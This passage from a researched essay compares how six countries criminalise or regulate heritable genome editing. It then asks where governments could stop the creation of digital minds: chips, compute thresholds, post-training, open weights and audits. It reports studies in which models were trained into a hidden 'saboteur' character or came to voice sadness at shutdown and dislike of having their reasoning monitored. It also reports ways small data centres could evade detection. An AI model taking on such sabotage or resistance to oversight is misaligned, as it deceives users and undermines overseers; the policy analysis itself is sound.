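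Canadian criminal law generally does not apply abroad unless an Act provides otherwise, and the Assisted Human Reproduction Act does not seem to. American drug law is also hard to apply to work done abroad. The FDA could object to Zhang's work because his team made the embryo in New York and exported it. If Bootstrap Bio had done every step in Honduras with local supplies, the agency would have had much less to object to.

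Even where the law covers offences committed abroad, they are hard to prosecute. The witnesses and laboratory records are in another country, whose government may see no reason to help. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries. A scientist who changes nationality may also fall outside the law. Still, investors, directors and senior staff often have homes and assets in the country they left, and such a law would make them more cautious about funding a move abroad.

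Prosecuting patients is harder to defend. Many voters would object to jailing parents who had travelled to avoid passing on a fatal disease, and the child would lose a parent. A state could reasonably exempt patients and prosecute only those who provide the procedure.

### Why there is no worldwide treaty

If every country enforced the same ban, people could not avoid it by going abroad. The United Nations' 2005 declaration on cloning does not create such a ban, because it is not binding and states disagree about what it forbids. A United Nations University report covered by Live Science recommended banning reproductive cloning everywhere and letting each country decide whether to allow strictly controlled research. Opponents of research cloning had already rejected that compromise.

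UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and ethics, tried next. A working group it set up in 2008 found that unclear international law made it harder for countries without rules to write their own. According to *How can a legally binding agreement on human cloning be established?* (2017), its member states resisted a treaty for several years and became more open to one in 2015, but had made no practical progress two years later. Langlois proposed copying the climate talks, in which governments share knowledge and make pledges instead of negotiating a single text. That might help countries that have no rules because they lack expertise. It would do little to stop a government that wanted the clinics, since nobody can enforce a pledge.

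The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 bans heritable changes to the genome and is binding on the roughly thirty countries that have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, partly because Britain thought it restricted embryo research too much and Germany thought it did too little to protect people unable to consent. The convention requires its members to provide suitable sanctions in their own law, but it has no inspectors or prosecutors. A committee that re-examined the ban in 2021 saw no case for changing it.

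A worldwide treaty on editing would also face the problem that many governments and scientific bodies oppose edited births only for now, so they may not want to bind themselves permanently. Britain and Australia would need an exception for mitochondrial donation.

The World Health Organization took a softer approach. Its expert committee's July 2021 recommendations included an international registry of genome-editing research and a way to report suspected illegal or unethical work. The committee also wanted the organisation to discourage scientists from moving research to countries with weak oversight. In the 2021 interview *Kazuto Kato*, the Japanese bioethicist said that some rogue clinics were already planning to use heritable changes to "improve" people.

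The reporting channel is probably the most useful proposal, because several scientists knew about He's plans and had no obvious place to report them, whereas a registry mostly records people who have nothing to hide. But the organisation can't punish anyone, so a report would help only if the country concerned acted on it.

### Can funders and insurers do what treaties cannot?

*Rogues and Regulation of Germline Editing* (Charo, 2019) argues that no single law can stop a determined scientist, but that many institutions acting together can make the work very difficult. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How to Stop Rogue Gene-Editing of Human Embryos?* lists these institutions as regulators, patent offices, funders and liability insurers, and quotes Charo's description of a "comprehensive ecosystem" of public and private bodies. A funder can refuse a grant, an insurer can refuse to cover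 a clinic that offers editing, and a patent holder can license a tool on condition that nobody uses it to start a pregnancy. Journals can also reject papers.

This is Kraakman's idea of gatekeepers applied to a whole industry. It has an advantage over criminal law in cross-border cases, because an insurer or investor can withdraw from a project in Honduras without an extradition.

Gatekeeping by funders, journals and patent owners would have done less to stop He Jiankui. He had his own money, and no journal published his paper on the twins, but they had already been born. He wanted recognition, so he might have changed his plans if he had firmly expected that no journal would ever accept such work. Patents were no obstacle, since a scientist working in secret doesn't ask for a licence. They matter more to a company that hopes to sell a treatment, but only in countries where the owner has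 a patent, and until it expires.

The record of the companies fits Charo's argument better. Bootstrap Bio failed because investors would not give it more money, and they had reason to doubt a product with no legal market in the United States. But this is one case, and young biotech companies often fail for ordinary reasons. Preventive raised nearly $30 million from wealthy supporters in the same year, so a few funders with strong convictions can replace the cautious ones. The work need not be expensive, either. Undark reports that Harrington once estimated the cost of editing an embryo at as little as a few thousand dollars, though that excludes years of safety research.

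Jacob Sherkow, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubted that even well-designed rules would hold across countries. In an essay quoted by the university, he was responding to an international commission's September 2020 report on heritable editing. Citing Charo's point that there will always be rogues, he asked what a country should do when it catches one of its own. Countries would have to choose between prison and fines, decide whether technicians and paying patients count as offenders, and work out how to rehabilitate offenders. If their answers differed, he warned, the result could be the "same fractured map" that exists now.

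Of these differences, the length of prison sentences matters least. Nagin's evidence suggests that a scientist would care less about whether a country threatened three years or ten than about whether anyone would investigate. Sherkow's question about who counts as an offender is more serious, because a company can split the work between countries. A technician might edit the embryo where only the transfer is a crime, and a doctor might transfer it where the law punishes only those who do the editing. Townsend wanted countries to bring their rules closer together for this sort of reason. They could start by agreeing to make both steps offences and to share evidence, which requires much less agreement than a treaty on the moral status of embryos.

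## Which model works better, and where does each fail?

Neither criminal law nor regulatory gatekeeping works well alone. Britain combines them, requiring a licence at each step before a pregnancy and backing the licences with prison sentences. It has the best chance of noticing a forbidden embryo transfer, and it has already managed one lawful exception successfully. Canada and the United States each rely mainly on one instrument, and both would probably learn of a breach only by luck.

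The table covers edited embryos and gives the maximum penalty for the main offence. Japan's prohibitions start in July 2027.

| Country | Act caught | Instrument | Who might notice a breach | Maximum penalty | Exceptions | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Knowingly making a heritable change to a human cell or laboratory embryo | Criminal offence | A colleague; by chance, an inspector checking consent forms | 10 years, $500,000, or both | None | Act of Parliament |
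| Australia | Intentionally making a heritable change; placing an edited embryo in a woman | Criminal offences, with licences for embryo research | Inspectors, in licensed research laboratories; elsewhere a colleague | 15 years | Mitochondrial donation, under licence | Act of the federal Parliament, with matching state laws |
| China | Implanting an edited embryo in "serious" circumstances | Criminal offence, with ministry rules on earlier steps | A hospital or ethics committee; in He Jiankui's case, a reporter | 7 years and a fine | None | The legislature amends the code; ministries rewrite their own rules |
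| Japan | Transferring an edited embryo, egg or sperm to a womb | Criminal offence, with advance notification of research | Officials, in laboratories that have notified; elsewhere an informant | 10 years, 10 million yen, or both | None for human pregnancies | Act of parliament; the Cabinet can add techniques |
| Britain | Placing in a woman anything but a permitted embryo, egg or sperm | Licences, backed by criminal offences | HFEA inspectors; the clinic's "person responsible" | 10 years, a fine, or both | Mitochondrial donation, under licence | Act of Parliament; regulations for mitochondrial disease only |
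| United States | Using an unapproved product on a patient without an IND | Drug regulation, closed to edited embryos by a yearly rider | No one routinely; the FDA, after publicity | 1 year; 3 for fraud or a repeat offence | None while the rider lasts | Congress, every year |

Even specialists find these rules hard to classify. Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, counted Canada and Australia among the countries with permanent bans and the United States among those with a temporary one. But he placed China and Britain in a more permissive group that did not expressly prohibit heritable editing. China's new criminal ban had taken effect four days before his review appeared online. Britain's ban was more than ten years old, and he may have overlooked it because the law lists what is permitted and never mentions editing.

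### The case for a crime

A criminal ban applies to everyone, including a scientist who has never held a licence, and it marks the act as wrong, not just unauthorised. No official can waive it, so anyone who wants to relax it has to persuade a legislature in public.

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, took this reasoning furthest. They described cloning and heritable editing as crimes against humanity "of a unique sort", because these techniques could change what it is to be human and so weaken the rights people share. In their view, no scientist or company had the authority to do this, and only a body representing everyone on the planet could allow it. They also borrowed environmental policy's precautionary principle, under which anyone proposing a risky activity must show that it is more likely to help than to harm. They thought only a ban would put this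 burden of proof on supporters, who would have to change the law before they could start.

One draft treaty would require states to act against anyone who starts a pregnancy with a cloned or edited embryo, and states could not opt out of any part of it. Its drafters wanted two new international crimes and hoped that the International Criminal Court would eventually try them, though they accepted that this might not be possible soon.

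The claim about the human species is weak for the edits that most families with a genetic disease would want. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on health research regulation, points out that replacing a harmful variant with a common one adds nothing new to humanity's gene pool. The label "crime against humanity" also fits badly when the case involves one doctor and one embryo. Established crimes against humanity, such as enslavement, are large-scale attacks on living people, whereas an edited child might be healthy. A national criminal ban does not need this argument, because it can rest on the danger to the child.

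### The case for a regulator

Much of the opposition to criminal bans came from Canada, while its government was drafting what became the 2004 Act. In *Clones, Controversy, and Criminal Law* (2001), Timothy Caulfield agreed that nobody should clone a child for now but objected to a fixed list of crimes in a statute. He argued that science would soon make the list look dated and that only Parliament could amend it. He also thought criminal law should be kept for conduct that most people condemn, and that safety was an odd reason for a rigid ban, because it would hinder the research needed to find out whether the technique was safe.

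Caulfield proposed a regulator that would license some activities and keep a "moratorium list" of others that were temporarily banned. It would have to consult widely before adding or removing entries, but it would not need to go back to Parliament. Doing anything on the list would be a crime.

Caulfield's colleague at the University of Alberta, Sanjeev Anand, replied in *Clones, Controversy, Confusion, and Criminal Law* (2002) that Caulfield's approach was still criminal law. A scientist convicted of breaking the regulator's list would face the same stigma and punishment as one convicted under a statute. Caulfield had only changed who wrote the list, which Anand thought was undemocratic. The experts writing it would probably be doctors and researchers, some of the people the law was meant to control, and they had no special authority on moral questions. Anand also saw nothing wrong with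 a law that scared scientists away from forbidden work, since that was its purpose.

Anand suggested a compromise that Caulfield had already come to support. The expert body would write the list, and each change would take effect unless the House of Commons voted to reject it. This answers the complaint about democracy fairly well, as long as members of parliament pay attention to what the experts send them.

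They still disagreed about speed. Anand noted that Parliament had introduced Canada's anti-terrorism law in October 2001 and brought many of its provisions into force by mid-December. Matthew Herder, in *Banning Bans on New Reproductive and Novel Genetic Technologies*, added that a law on MPs' pay had taken ten days. By contrast, Health Canada did not expect new blood-safety regulations, based on standards first drafted in 1997, to be fully in place until 2005. Herder concluded that the speed of a change depends on political will, not on whether the rule is a statute or a regulation.

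Caulfield (2002) replied in *A Rejoinder to Professor Anand* that Canada had already spent almost ten years trying to legislate on reproduction. According to a government paper he quoted, Parliament finds it easy to create crimes but difficult to reduce the penalties later.

Caulfield was right about Canada, where the editing ban has not changed since 2004. But statutes are not always so rigid, since Australia and Britain have both amended theirs to allow more. Both had a working regulator that could supervise whatever their parliaments permitted, and Canada lacks one. That may explain part of the difference, although three countries are too few to prove it.

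Caulfield's argument about public consensus applies more to research than to births. He cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of Canadians accepted cloning human tissue for medical purposes, but acknowledged in *Politics, Prohibitions and the Lost Public Perspective* that there was clear evidence of a consensus in favour of banning reproductive cloning. By his own test, a criminal ban limited to cloned births was justified.

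The Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further than Caulfield on edited births. Its 2018 report accepted heritable editing in principle, but asked for more safety research and wide public discussion first. It recommended that the HFEA license the practice case by case if Parliament changed the law. Supporters of a ban could reply that each approval makes the next one harder to refuse. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* offers an answer from embryo testing, which the HFEA allows only for "serious" conditions. The word is vague, but the rule has worked because a known body decides the doubtful cases. However, the HFEA has now approved hundreds of conditions. Supporters of a fixed limit will see this as the gradual expansion they predicted, while supporters of careful case-by-case decisions will think the system is working.

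### Five tests

The Canadian debate paid little attention to detection. Herder came closest, arguing that the bill's inspectors would guard against secret work and that honest scientists need not fear false accusations from people with expert knowledge. But the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling removed the inspectors' main reason to visit laboratories. Britain does best at detection because its rules govern where people may work with embryos and who may do it, whereas American rules mainly govern products, as Charo explained in Issues in Science and Technology. For countries that allow research cloning, Annas and colleagues suggested forbidding anyone who works in fertility treatment to make or possess a cloned embryo, so that finding one in a clinic would prove a breach.

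No model reliably keeps up with new techniques, because each depends on definitions. Before Australia had national laws, the state of Victoria defined an embryo as beginning at syngamy, when the chromosomes of egg and sperm come together. This never happens in cloning by nuclear transfer, so the definition did not cover it. South Australia banned cloning but defined it as splitting an embryo, which also left out nuclear transfer. The same kind of mistake undid Britain's licensing rules in 2001. Japan has the most practical remedy, since its Cabinet can add a technique without a new Act, but this only works if ministers learn about the technique before someone uses it.

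The burden on lawful research varies. In Canada and Australia, scientists may not know what is legal. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* summarises an article by Olga Pandos, who finds Australia's statutes so ambiguous that researchers may avoid lawful projects. In Britain, they have to wait for approval. When Herder was writing, the HFEA had left an application by the Roslin Institute, where Dolly was cloned, undecided for more than a year. China and the United States burden laboratory work least, because their main rules apply only when someone tries to start a pregnancy.

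Herder doubted that criminal bans drive scientists away. He cited Jose Cibelli, one of the first researchers to try nuclear transfer with human embryos, who left an American company for Michigan State University even though Michigan bans all human cloning. This is only one case, but it shows that a strict law doesn't always keep scientists away.

Britain and Australia, which license mitochondrial donation, have the most room for exceptions. Bubela and colleagues thought it unclear whether Canada could prosecute parents who had the treatment in a country that allows it. In the United States, an exception would be hard to keep narrow. Charo pointed out that once the FDA approves a product, doctors can generally use it for other conditions and patients. If Congress let the agency approve an editing treatment for one fatal disease, Congress would need a separate rule to stop clinics from using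 it for milder ones.

Criminal statutes survive political change best. Canada closed its fertility agency, but its criminal bans stayed in force, whereas the American rider could lapse in any year. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of their article, Bernard Lo and his co-authors wanted a cloning ban with no end date. Legislators could lift it only after public debate, so it would not end "simply because a ban was not renewed". The rider has still lasted more than ten years, partly because few politicians want to be blamed for dropping it.

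However, officials can stop enforcing a criminal ban even though they cannot relax its text. A Canadian government that disliked section 5 could cut the inspection budget, or its Attorney General could refuse consent to prosecute.

### Is the choice a real one?

Herder thought the division between "prohibitive" and "regulatory" laws was flawed, because the British Act, which critics of Canada's bill held up as a model of regulation, also threatens offenders with prison. Caulfield's regulator would have needed criminal penalties too. Annas and colleagues wanted the harshest label for the banned conduct, but their treaty would also require every country to oversee its fertility clinics.

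Ordinary drug regulation combines criminal bans and regulatory gatekeeping in the same way. Bubela and colleagues note that Health Canada's detailed rules on drugs and clinical trials rest on criminal prohibitions, such as the ban on selling adulterated drugs. They suggest that the problem with Canada's law may be "the lack of an attendant regulatory scheme" rather than its use of criminal law.

Canada since 2010 is the purest case of a criminal ban. It has a clear offence and a long prison sentence, but no list of the laboratories able to break the law and no body that can tell a scientist whether an experiment is legal. The United States is the purest case of gatekeeping, although even there the FDA's authority rests on a criminal offence. The country has no federal law that makes the birth of a genome-edited child an offence in itself, no licensing of fertility clinics, and no permanent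 rule barring applications.

Adding the missing regulator or criminal ban would be easier in some countries than in others. Canada's Parliament could create a research agency, as Bubela and colleagues propose, but the provinces have authority over ordinary fertility clinics. The US Congress could make it a crime to transfer an edited embryo and leave laboratory research alone, as China has done, but the same compromise on cloning failed in Congress.

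Britain's combination is the best of the six for preventing births of edited or cloned children, and Australia's comes next. Japan's may prove nearly as good, but it can't be judged until the Act takes effect. A country without Britain's network of inspected clinics could not copy its system cheaply. It would probably achieve more with a short offence aimed at embryo transfer, and a duty on clinics to record where each embryo came from, than with a long list of crimes.

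### One embryo in six countries

Suppose that in 2028, with the laws otherwise unchanged, a private fertility clinic treats a couple with a family history of heart disease. Its embryologist switches off the cholesterol gene PCSK9 in their embryo by epigenome editing, which adds chemical marks without changing the DNA sequence. A doctor who knows about the treatment transfers the embryo. The marks might last for the child's life, but the body erases most of them when it makes eggs and sperm, so the child's children would probably not inherit them.

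In Canada, the prosecutor would have to show that the embryologist altered the embryo's genome and that the alteration could pass to descendants. The defence would deny both. Anand explained that when a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, Canadian courts must choose the reading that favours the accused, so the clinic would probably win. The government might still have a case under ordinary drug law.

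Australia's offences raise the same doubts, because they too depend on a heritable change to the genome. The prosecutor would also have to show that the embryologist intended the change to be heritable, and a clinic that wanted only to protect one child could deny that intent. The clinic might still lose the accreditation it needs to offer fertility treatment.

A Chinese court would have to decide whether the embryo was "genetically edited" and then whether the circumstances were "serious". It might well say yes to both, since the words are broad and judges have wide discretion. Even if it said no, the clinic would probably have broken the 2026 regulation on new biomedical technologies, which applies regardless of technique.

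In Japan, the transfer would carry up to ten years in prison only if the Cabinet had already issued an order adding this method to the Act. An order issued even a day later would not cover it, because Japan's constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them.

In Britain, the permitted-embryo rule excludes any embryo whose DNA someone has altered. If the embryologist attached the marks to the DNA itself, a prosecutor could argue that this altered the DNA, even though the sequence stayed the same. If the marks were on the proteins that DNA winds around, the main offence might not apply. But the clinic may use embryos only as its licence allows, and no licence would cover this treatment. The HFEA could suspend the licence at once, without waiting for a court to decide what "altered" means. Staff could also face up to two years in prison for using an embryo outside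 the licence.

The method matters least under American law, because the clinic would need an IND however it had changed the embryo. Going ahead without one would be an offence if a court accepted the FDA's claim of authority over embryos. But the rider might not cover the method, since it applies only to a "heritable genetic modification". In that case, a more careful clinic could file an application, and the FDA would have 30 days to review it and decide whether to order a hold. The clinic in this example never applied, so the agency would probably learn of the case only if someone reported it.

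## Where could the making of a digital mind be stopped?

Unlike the clinic in that example, the makers of an AI system have no embryo to transfer. Their product is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. To find a place to stop them, a government would have to look at each stage of production, from the chip factory to the user.

### From chip to user

Production starts with chips designed for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins each one to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Nvidia, the leading designer, accounts for around 70 per cent of global sales, according to BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence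 the trajectory of powerful AI?*. Outsiders can watch the factories and follow shipments, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. Like eggs in cloning and heritable genome editing, chips are a scarce physical input that every attempt needs, but a chip can be reused for years to run whatever its owner chooses.

Companies install the chips in data centres, and a developer either owns one or rents time from a cloud provider. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, mostly by its cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier knows how much power it uses, but neither the images nor the power records show what the chips are computing. A clinic's laboratory is similar, because lawful and forbidden work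 there look the same from outside.

The large training run, or pre-training, comes next, and it resembles making an embryo that nobody has edited yet. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months while the system learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, which produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs. An inspector measuring power use and network traffic inside the data centre could probably tell that one was under way.

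In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights in further, usually shorter, training runs so that it answers questions, reasons through problems and refuses some requests. Developers also give the model its character at this stage. One team can do the work, and anyone else who has the weights can redo it. From outside, post-training looks like any other computing job. It corresponds to editing the embryo, and in both cases most of the evidence is in the records of the people who did the work.

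The developer then stores the weights. A company with a closed model keeps them private and lets customers use the model over the internet, while a company with an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Stored weights resemble a frozen embryo in that nothing happens until someone uses them, but they can be used repeatedly, whereas a clinic can use a frozen embryo only once.

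Finally, somebody hosts the model, which means running it for users. The developer or one of a few cloud companies hosts a closed model. Any firm with servers can host an open model, and small open models can run on a laptop. Users can see the model's behavior and its statements about itself, but these are poor evidence of whether it has experiences. Hosting is the stage most like embryo transfer, although there is no limit on how many people can do it.

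### Why compute is the usual candidate

The steps that need many chips are the easiest to control. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, argues for governing AI through compute, the computing power that trains and runs it. Compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide, and quantifiable because chips and their operations can be counted. It is also excludable, because a government can keep chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is necessary, since the most capable systems need enormous training runs. Together, these properties nearly meet the definition of a chokepoint.

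Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also treat compute as the main point of intervention, and grade how ready each measure is. Authorities could use existing technology to track chip shipments, inspect data centres and limit training compute. The paper gives its lowest readiness grade to building location tracking or usage limits into chips, and to monitoring consumer computers.

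Several proposals would cap the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI far smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

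Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the ceiling at up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous. Choosing a limit for digital minds would be even harder, because researchers can test whether a model helps people build weapons but have no agreed test for whether it has experiences.

The European Union's AI Act already sets compute thresholds, though their purpose is to manage risks to the public, not to prevent digital minds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and may pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify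 the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, assess the risks, report serious incidents and keep records of the training for the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Like Japan's rules for embryo laboratories, the Act requires notice but not permission, though it has no 60-day wait.

A ceiling also depends on finding the people who ignore it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how small a data centre would have to be to escape notice. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a program that classified satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts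 in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on that single analysis, and that someone who deliberately hid a data centre might conceal a larger one.

### Character comes after the large run

A developer can change a model's character a great deal after the large training run, so a gate at that run would not fully control what kind of mind came out. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) took small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google and gave each of them 11 different characters. One was loving, one flattered the user, and one was timid, apologised too much and constantly sought reassurance. Another was a saboteur that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice.

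For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person sentences describing how the model should behave. A larger model answered a set of questions in character, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote about itself and held conversations with itself in character, and the researchers trained it again on 12,000 of these texts.

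To measure the change, they repeatedly told each model to choose and adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, and a separate model judged which it had chosen. Before the training, the three companies' models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. Afterwards the correlation was 0.87, so models with different origins ended up with similar characters. The new characters also resisted attempts to break them better than characters set by written instructions alone, and the models lost little or no general ability.

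A rough calculation shows how little compute such a change needs. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The largest of the three models has 8 billion weights. If the 12,000 texts averaged 2,000 tokens, they contained 24 million tokens, and training on them took about 6 × 8 billion × 24 million, or roughly 10^18 FLOP. If the other stages, including generating the text, took a hundred times as much computation, the total would be about 10^20 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring and a hundred-thousandth of the EU's higher threshold. Assuming an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, one chip could do the work in a little over a day.

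The EU's rules leave this kind of work alone. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and the Commission expects most modifications to fall below this. If the person cannot find or estimate the original figure, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's note, explains that they should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the estimate above. The rule is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, which is to let companies build on existing models without heavy paperwork, but a similar rule could not prevent mind design. The draft treaty separately caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, but changing a model's character would take far less compute than that too.

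Retraining can also lead a model to express wishes it was not trained to express. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models to say they were conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, and dislike of having their reasoning monitored, none of which the training text mentioned. The effect was larger in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in two open-weight models. Such statements are not good evidence that a system feels anything. But a government that wanted to forbid systems that dread being switched off would worry about this sort of training, which a limit on large training runs would not cover.

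The large run still matters, because post-training works with what pre-training has made possible, and Chua and colleagues' results varied between models. Some theories of consciousness also link experience to a system's architecture (how its parts are connected), which the developer chooses before training begins. If a law forbade building systems able to suffer, and that ability depended on architecture, a gate before the large run would be well placed to enforce it, though it would come too early to regulate motives and character.

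### A threshold that loses ground every year

Compute thresholds would weaken over time even if the large run settled everything. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold catches less each year. If the compute needed falls r-fold a year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, taken from a 2024 study. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years (1 ÷ 0.477). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, at which the same drop would take about 1.3 years (1 ÷ 0.778).

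The newer estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had trained the models in each generation in the same way but at different sizes, so the comparison showed how much ability rises with compute alone. They attributed any further improvement over time to better methods. The estimates varied widely between generations, at about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. At 50-fold, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about seven months, and at 1 it would never fall. They were suspicious of the 20-fold result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they counted only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

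Suppose that some forbidden kind of mind needs 10^25 FLOP today, and that each chip again does 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Compute needed | When, at 3-fold a year | When, at 6-fold a year | Training time on 1,000 chips | Training time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | now | now | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | in 2.1 years | in 1.3 years | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | in 4.2 years | in 2.6 years | 28 hours | 12 days |

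A patient developer with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could already finish the run in four months. Within about two years, a container of 100 chips might do it in the same time. These times are optimistic because they leave out failed runs and experiments and assume that the developer knows the latest methods. But published methods and models make that knowledge easier to get.

A shortcut called distillation reduces the compute further. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and most rules count only the small model's run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Post-training can also add a lot of ability with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 with less than 10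 per cent extra compute, and the score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Developers have since used much more compute for this kind of training, so it may no longer be a small addition at the largest companies.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, and the Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technology changes. But each reduction would cover more small firms and universities, most of them doing nothing a government would want to forbid. Scher and colleagues warn that if present trends continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They justify this by the risk of human extinction. A government that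 only wanted to prevent certain kinds of digital mind would find such restrictions much harder to defend.

All of this assumes that a digital mind would need a large model. If a small system could suffer, the ceiling would not cover it from the start.

### Copies without births

An edited embryo can normally produce at most one child. Each further child requires a new embryo, a transfer and a nine-month pregnancy, and someone may notice at any stage. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can start a thousand copies in minutes, and running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did, so the police might find one copy and never learn of the others.

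Software has no clear moment of birth. Developers run a model throughout its training to test it, long before they release it. If running the system produces experience, a digital mind may exist before its developer has finished making it. Legislators could aim embryo laws at transfer to the uterus partly because few people think an embryo a few days old can feel anything. A ban on releasing a digital mind might apply only after the mind had been running for months, while a ban on running one would have to cover ordinary testing.

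Enforcement is simpler for digital minds in one respect, because officials can switch off a computer without touching anyone's body. They can also seize a set of weights and store it without running it, much as Canadian officials must try to preserve a seized embryo. People would probably disagree about whether storing a digital mind protected or wronged it, as they do about freezing embryos.

Copying matters most for open weights. Barnett and colleagues warn that it is very hard to stop people from using powerful weights once they are public. Anyone can retrain them, as Maiya and colleagues did before publishing their retrained models, including the saboteur, with the data and code. Some researchers are trying to build models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but Barnett and colleagues rate this approach at the lowest grade of readiness.

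Open models also limit what a rule for closed ones can achieve. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on many tests. Scher and colleagues guess that if American companies paused on their own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The gap between closed and open models varies by task and changes with each release, but if it is usually a matter of months, a rule that bound only closed developers would not delay a forbidden design for long.

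### Which points remain usable

The best place to start is with the companies that train the largest models, because there are few of them, governments know who they are, and they do their own post-training. Epoch AI thinks training compute is still useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny, because developers roughly decide it in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. A compute threshold could therefore determine which companies a regulator watches, while the rules themselves covered post-training. The regulator could ask what character a company had chosen for its model, what data it had used and how it had tested the result. Britain's HFEA keeps track of embryo laboratories in much the same way. But a threshold would miss small developers, and more of them as the compute needed falls.

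Cloud providers could close some of that gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks the notification before supplying the chips. The Board compares this to the identity checks banks must make to prevent money laundering. The system would suit large training runs, but a provider would have no reason to question a customer who rented one chip for a day. Developers could also rent chips in a country with looser rules, as the Board notes, much as John Zhang's team took an embryo to Mexico.

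Companies that retrain models for customers, or host them for many users, know more. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so outside researchers who want to retrain it have to send their training text to a company that can read it. That company could refuse text meant to produce a forbidden character, which would make it a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, with the usual conflict of interest. People can retrain an open model on their own computers without going through such a company.

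Audits of training records would help because outsiders cannot yet inspect a mind's design directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that current techniques for examining the inner workings of AI systems are inadequate to verify them reliably for other parties. An auditor can therefore learn less about a model's character from its weights than a laboratory can learn about a suspected edit from an embryo's DNA. Training records can be much easier to interpret. A ten-sentence description of the character the makers wanted is good evidence of intent, and an auditor could repeat part of the declared training to check whether it produces the same weights.

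Auditors would still miss some things. A developer could leave a short extra training run out of the records, and even complete records might not reveal a trait. Chua and colleagues' models expressed wishes that appeared nowhere in their training text, and Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits passed from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. Auditors would therefore also need to test the finished model and talk to the people who built it. Barnett and colleagues consider outside testing and protected whistleblower channels technically ready now. Such channels might have exposed He Jiankui's plans earlier.

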